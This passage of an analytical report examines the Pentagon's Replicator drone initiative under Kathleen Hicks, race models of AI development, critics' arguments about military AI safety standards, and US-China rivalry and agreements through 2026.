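Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a proposal that companies pledge to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, and the winner can take more precautions. This approach is harder to apply to rival armed forces, which can't easily share a military advantage.

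Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can make disaster more likely in the model. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, its formulas give an average chance of disaster of 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% if everyone knows everything. This seems to favor secrecy, though Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Hicks herself advised the Pentagon to be "careful about what we say and what we show". Her reason, according to Olay's report, was that China's industrial capacity and theft of intellectual property made the Chinese "talented fast followers".

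In a newer model, by contrast, a race to disaster is not inevitable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. They race perpetually if the risk is low, but a high risk rules that out.

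### From one decisive AI to many military systems

Hicks wanted the Pentagon to field many systems over several years, not build a single AI that would decide everything, so there was no finish line or single winner. A military can also learn from its early failures, whereas the teams in the model get only one attempt.

The model also assumes that a disaster ruins every team, but a drone with bad software mostly endangers its own side's mission and any civilians nearby. *To regulate or not* (2019) fits that case better. It models a race with many rounds of development, in which careful developers use more resources and move more slowly, while careless ones bear the risk themselves. Bearing the risk should encourage caution, but it may not be enough. According to Bova and colleagues, research with models of this type found that companies often ignore safety norms unless policy gives them a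 reason to comply.

The original model better fits some military accidents, because they would harm both countries. CNAS (2022) noted that nuclear command systems in both countries still required a human decision, but that shipboard defenses that might be involved in a naval confrontation did not. If one fired on a Chinese vessel by mistake, it could start a war that harmed both countries.

The model best fits the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, where the fear is that the AI will escape human control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing gives researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next arrives, so they know less about safety at every level of capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Neither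 argument is about Hicks's program, which aimed at adoption. They apply to it only to the extent that military demand and talk of rivalry push companies to develop more powerful models faster.

The Pentagon did use rivalry as a reason not to slow down. In March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many academics signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing powerful AI. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replied in May that some people wanted to pause for six months. "No", he said. "Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). He feared that a pause would let China or Russia take the lead, and said the United States could develop AI responsibly, "with our democratic values".

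Sherman's statement is the clearest case of an official using the race to reject a safety proposal, but Hicks didn't make it, and it doesn't show that a pause would have made military systems safer. The department refused to stop work altogether but was still willing to hold back particular tools, as Hicks's caution about language models showed six months later.

### Adoption and cutting corners

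Scharre shares many of the critics' fears but rejects the phrase "AI arms race." He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which an arms race requires abnormal growth in military spending, above 10% a year and sometimes as high as 25%, compared with a normal 4% to 5%. Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

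In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was about 1%, and said, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." He called the contest an "adoption competition". If American laboratories are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones but the American military is five or ten years behind the laboratories, that lead means little. Hicks had made much the same point when she blamed slow adoption rather than a lack of innovation.

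The spending figures are less conclusive than Scharre suggests. Wallace's test is about growth, and a small share of a budget can still be growing fast. The estimates also predate the "AI-first" strategy of January 2026. But they show that for years the Pentagon spent far less on AI than its talk implied.

Scharre's warning about testing applies whatever the contest is called. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state but, under schedule pressure, carried out only 33. In April 2000 the condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

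The V-22 case shows that haste can kill, but the pressure came from a budget deadline, so it does not show that rivalry with China causes haste. It is still relevant to Replicator, which had its own public deadline. Scharre adds that a slow bureaucracy does not guarantee safety, because a program can take decades and still skip important tests. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment. The Pentagon could have been too slow, as Hicks said, and still rush the wrong part of a program, as her critics warn.

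Scharre thought Hicks's public remarks on safety set "a constructive tone". In May 2021 she had ordered a framework for testing AI and monitoring it in use. He advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", and Hicks usually spoke of strategic competition. In 2024 she listed "safer" among the qualities that would decide the contest, which in principle makes safety something to compete over. But outsiders can count drones and check dates more easily than they can judge a system's safety, and Replicator's public targets were a number and a date.

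### Whether lower standards weaken the military

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that race framing defeats its own purpose. They direct their argument mainly at AI companies and AI safety organizations, not at Hicks.

Khlaaf and West begin with risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. Engineers express these as numbers. On one scale for safety-critical equipment, a system at the lowest level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and a system at the highest level no more than 0.01%. Khlaaf and West say that elected representatives, regulators and experts set such limits for nuclear power even during the Cold War. AI has no comparable limits, so companies have set their own, using the race with China to justify accepting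 more risk.

Khlaaf and West argue that companies then replaced established methods with weaker ones that have similar names. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one particular use. AI companies often rely instead on general tests of what a model can do, but a model that solves puzzles well may still be bad at identifying targets. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements.

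A military that relies on such tests may field systems with undetected faults. An enemy could tamper with the data or software that a commercial model depends on, and one model's mistakes could carry into the next stage of an attack. Critics cite Israel's reported use of AI to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic. Such weaknesses would leave a country that lowered its standards to beat China less able to do so.

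Khlaaf and West agree with Hicks that safety is part of military performance, but disagree about whether the Pentagon was achieving it. Its Task Force Lima on generative AI took the "capabilities evaluation" approach they criticize. They also want governments to abandon "hollow" frameworks built on words such as "responsible". Their challenge to Hicks is fair, because the Pentagon's principle that AI must be "reliable" sets no limit on how often a system may fail.

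The critics' evidence that race talk caused the lower standards is weaker. Companies also want sales, and might prefer easy tests even if they had no Chinese rival. Models have improved greatly since April 2025, which weakens the critics' claim that they can't solve problems unlike those in their training data. But better models can still be vulnerable to sabotage, and even a generally better model needs to be tested for each particular military use.

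### Whether rivals can still agree

Some critics fear that rivalry will make safety agreements impossible. But Jake Sullivan, Hicks's colleague in the Biden administration and the National Security Advisor, favored "managed competition", in which the two countries "compete like hell" but keep guardrails against conflict, according to 80,000 Hours. Unofficial talks have also continued through years of tension. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*.

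Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips that week.

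The two leaders agreed on something despite their rivalry, but the rivalry may have limited how much they could agree on. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The understanding is also vague. Bessent spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which is a much weaker limit. A commander who launches a swarm and lets it choose its targets is involved in the decision, so both countries could keep the promise without changing any weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be difficult to check,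 because the same drone might wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on software that a foreign inspector would probably never see.

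## What happened when the Pentagon acted on the argument

Replicator was the main test of Hicks's claim that leadership could speed up adoption. She chose one kind of technology, set a public deadline, and used her authority to remove obstacles. The most detailed account of the effort is a history that Hicks and Sherman, both insiders, published in June 2026.

### One big bet

Hicks and Sherman took their model partly from Robert Gates, who as Secretary of Defense ordered a crash program to buy mine-resistant vehicles. Casualties in those vehicles were about 75% lower than in Humvees. But Gates was buying proven technology with almost unlimited wartime money. Hicks wanted similar speed in peacetime, with technology that was still changing.

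In June 2023 Hicks's adviser Joy Shanaberger suggested that the Pentagon's leaders concentrate on a single capability they could deliver soon. Success would persuade the rest of the department to buy other things faster. They first called the plan a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing". Hicks chose attritable drones and boats because the services had neglected uncrewed systems for decades, and because Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters responsible for the region around China, wanted them.

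Gates had run his push for surveillance aircraft through a central task force. Hicks thought such task forces didn't change the services' habits, so she had the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines nominate and buy the systems. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, coordinated the work. Every few months, Hicks and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs met with the senior officials involved and settled disputes.

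Hicks announced the goal of "multiple thousands" of systems early and told few people beforehand. Hicks and Sherman say this stopped opponents from weakening the plan. It also committed the Pentagon to a number before anyone had chosen which systems to buy.

### Faster choices, late money

The Pentagon usually takes one to two years to confirm that commanders need a capability and to choose systems that provide it. Replicator's team did both steps at the same time, and Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her speech. The first systems reached troops in May 2024. This speed is the best evidence for her view that much of the delay came from offices waiting for one another.

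Some of the speed came from choosing products that already existed. The Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, had already been used in Ukraine. Aditi Kumar, then DIU's deputy director, said its maker was still producing only single digits of them, according to the event transcript in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). In that case Replicator's task was to increase production, which is easier than getting a new design to work.

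Hicks budgeted about $500 million a year for two years. Kumar put the price of typical American drones at $150,000 to $200,000, so $1 billion would buy roughly 5,000 to 6,700 of them, but the Pentagon also had to pay for boats and software with that money. The goal was therefore affordable, but with little money to spare if anything went wrong.

Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Hicks and Sherman believe that a $500 million item in a law signed in July 2025 supplied the missing money, but by then the deadline was a month away. They blame the budget process, which is partly fair. But Hicks had complained about stopgap budgets in 2023, and her plan depended on Congress passing budgets more promptly than it had for years.

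### Hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025

The Pentagon has not published how many systems it had fielded by the August 2025 deadline. The best public figure comes from T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase at DIU. He told the Brookings audience that when he left, the team had delivered "hundreds" of drones and put thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman say he left in June 2025.

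Several later reports repeat Allen's figure. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes the figure of "hundreds" to one former official and lists the Brookings event among its sources. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* cites the Congressional Research Service. The Washington Times (2025), which interviewed current and former officials, also concluded that the Pentagon seemed to have fielded only hundreds by the target date.

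The Pentagon probably missed the goal. Deliveries may have risen in July and August, but they would have had to rise very steeply to meet it. In June 2025 Hegseth told Congress only that the initiative had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands. Hicks and Sherman say it was on track when they left in January 2025, but they "cannot say for sure" whether it met the deadline. They mention that wind and wildfires in California disrupted production at AeroVironment, maker of the Switchblade, but the company was one supplier among many.

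Allen considered the result a success because many units had started with nothing. One Army brigade commander had no modern drones when he took over. He received Switchblades and two types of reconnaissance drone, and found in exercises that they were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought ground forces needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

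There is less public evidence on whether the systems suited a war with China. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether they had the range for the Pacific and could operate in its weather. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the first group met Indo-Pacific Command's needs, but the report is classified in full.

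*Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, called for action to assess DIU's progress. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the unit had still not set measures for judging its work more than a year after announcing a new strategy. The audit covered DIU as a whole, but the criticism matters for Replicator because Hicks wanted the initiative to change how the Pentagon buys things, which is much harder to measure than deliveries.

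### How autonomous the systems were

The hardware for the autonomous systems Hicks had promised turned out to be easier than the software. Kumar said that after the August 2023 speech she had concentrated on getting more machines, and only later saw that "the real challenge" was software. Software mattered because a commander can't use thousands of drones well if each needs its own pilot.

The team spent about six months just gathering the Pentagon's scattered data into a few places where developers could use it. Hicks had ordered the department to make its data accessible in May 2021, more than two years before Replicator began. The second group of systems, which she approved in 2024, focused more on software for communication and for helping different machines work together.

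In August 2025 Kumar said the technology was "not there yet" for groups of either identical or mixed drones. She said the difficulty rose sharply once a group exceeded about 30 machines. David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, said the military could at least imagine swarms of similar aircraft, but that coordinating machines in the air, on the water and underwater was further off. Replicator was therefore delivering drones before it had software to command them in the numbers Hicks had in mind.

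A Wall Street Journal investigation found similar problems, according to Responsible Statecraft, which belongs to the institute where Hartung works and is hardly neutral. Some systems were unreliable or too expensive to buy in quantity, and others were unfinished or existed only as concepts when the Pentagon chose them. A software fault caused two drone boats to collide in a test off California. Kumar said such failures are the purpose of testing and that the team had deliberately bet on some unproven designs. Both points are reasonable, but betting on unproven designs makes it harder to deliver a fixed number of systems within two years.

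### After the deadline

The Pentagon moved Replicator from DIU to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025) reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said of the initiative in December 2025, "It's alive". By then it was focusing on larger attack drones, which experts generally agree the distances of the Pacific require.

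Hicks had also wanted a process that the Pentagon could repeat. Replicator 2, which Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin launched in September 2024, was meant to buy defenses against small drones. The Pentagon announced the first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026, more than 15 months later. A change of administration and a reorganization explain some of the delay, but a lasting reform has to survive such disruptions.

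Supporters say that Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys technology, and that Hegseth has since adopted its methods on a larger scale. The Pentagon, however, told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had not been a template for Hegseth's reforms and was one of many cases in which the department had gone "around the existing system". Both sides have an interest in this dispute, since former officials want credit and their successors want to look original.

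Hegseth has reversed one of Hicks's main choices, which was to rely on the military services to change from within. He evidently doesn't expect them to do so. In July 2026 he created an office for uncrewed systems that takes authority away from the services (Scanlon 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would both buy drones and use them (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

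The new command is still mostly a plan. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memorandum sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. That is more than four years after Hicks announced Replicator.

DAWG received $225.9 million for 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, according to *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion article in Defense One. Only about $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, and the rest depended on a separate bill that Congress might not pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warned that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not fix the military's shortages.

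### Whether Beijing believed it

Hicks wanted all this to deter China, but adoption alone can't do that. A Chinese planner can count ships in satellite photographs, but a drone with excellent swarming software looks the same as one whose software fails. The United States could also easily exaggerate what its software does, so China has reason to discount American claims. A public demonstration would be more convincing, but it would also help the PLA work out how to defeat the swarm.

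Hicks and her team tried to manage this by publicizing the purpose and timetable while hiding most details. Hicks and Sherman say they consulted intelligence experts on wording that would suit both Chinese and allied audiences. They named only some of the systems, and only after checking the makers' defenses against hacking. They agreed with Congress to publish a figure for 2024 funding, "more than $200,000,000", that was lower than the real total.

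The military hid its exercises too. Paparo said that his forces were practicing live with the drones, but in "secure spaces" outside the western Pacific. Chinese observers thus learned that the exercises were happening but did not see whether the drones worked. The secrecy also frustrated members of Congress and the technology companies Hicks was courting, and DIU itself wanted to announce more systems.

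Chinese state television covered Replicator within days. On August 31, 2023, China Central Television broadcast a segment called "Pentagon Launches 'Replicator' Plan Against China", showing a hologram of Hicks beside a newscaster above a virtual Pentagon. A year later, the broadcaster's military channel showed a half-hour program on the "conspiracy" behind Replicator, whose opening sequence included part of Hicks's speech. Hicks and Sherman concluded that their words had "touched a nerve".

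The broadcasts show that Beijing was paying attention, but not that it was afraid. Hicks reported in August 2024 that Chinese commentary had called the plan "impossible to achieve" and "a fantasy". If Chinese commanders agreed, Replicator was not deterring them. But state media might also mock a weapon that worries the armed forces, so the ridicule proves little either way. Changes in what the PLA does, such as new defenses against swarms or different exercises around Taiwan, would be better evidence, but Hicks and Sherman cite none.

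### Why the absence of an attack proves little

China has not invaded Taiwan since Hicks announced Replicator, but it had not done so in the years before either. If the chance of an attack was 2% a year without Replicator and 1% with it, the initiative would have halved the danger. Yet the chance of three peaceful years would be about 94% without it and 97% with it, so an observer could hardly tell from three years of peace whether Replicator had reduced the danger.

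Chinese leaders also had other reasons to hold back, including American submarines and the economic cost of a war. Troops had received only hundreds of drones by mid-2025, so any early effect must have come mostly from what Beijing expected Replicator to become.

Announcing a deadline before having the weapons also risks encouraging an attack, because a government that believes its rival will be much stronger in two years has a reason to attack sooner. Nothing suggests that Beijing reasoned this way about Replicator.

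### The American lead in 2026

In March 2024 Hicks said that the United States had better chips, talent and technology than China. By late 2026, which country is ahead depends on whether one compares AI models, military use or drone production.

The United States still leads in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Scharre estimated the lead at six to 12 months in October 2025, and Bessent still assumed there was one in November 2026. Washington also continues to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would make little sense if China could make equally good ones. Hicks's claim therefore holds up on this point, though, as Scharre argued, slow adoption can cancel out the military benefit.

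There is good evidence that the United States is slow to adopt new military technology, but not that it is behind China. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained of a "lagging pace" in buying innovative technologies during 2026. In its 2026 review of major weapons, GAO said that earlier attempts to move faster had left the Pentagon with "slow, linear development approaches". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* criticized the department for moving its chief AI office from the top leadership into its research branch. All three judge the Pentagon against its own needs. Comparing it with China's military would require similar evidence about the PLA, which does not publish such audits.

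China is clearly ahead in drone manufacturing. Hicks and Sherman write that the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts, which left American forces trying to avoid a Chinese supply chain. Allen said that almost all processing of the critical minerals used in batteries takes place in China and Malaysia. American companies would therefore find it hard to expand production quickly in a war with China, even with enough money.

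The Pentagon bought very few drones compared with the number used in a modern war. The Defense Innovation Unit told Congress in 2025 that Ukraine had made about two million drones in 2024, while the Pentagon planned to buy about 4,000 in 2025. Many of Ukraine's drones are small and cheap, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. In July 2026 a Pentagon spokesman said that America's adversaries together make millions of uncrewed systems a year, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), but he gave no separate figure for China.

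Manufacturing matters most for Replicator, because Hicks proposed to counter China's numerical advantage with many cheap machines. Better software could make each drone more useful, and a defender may need fewer drones than an invader. But in a long war both sides would have to replace their losses, and China has the larger drone industry.
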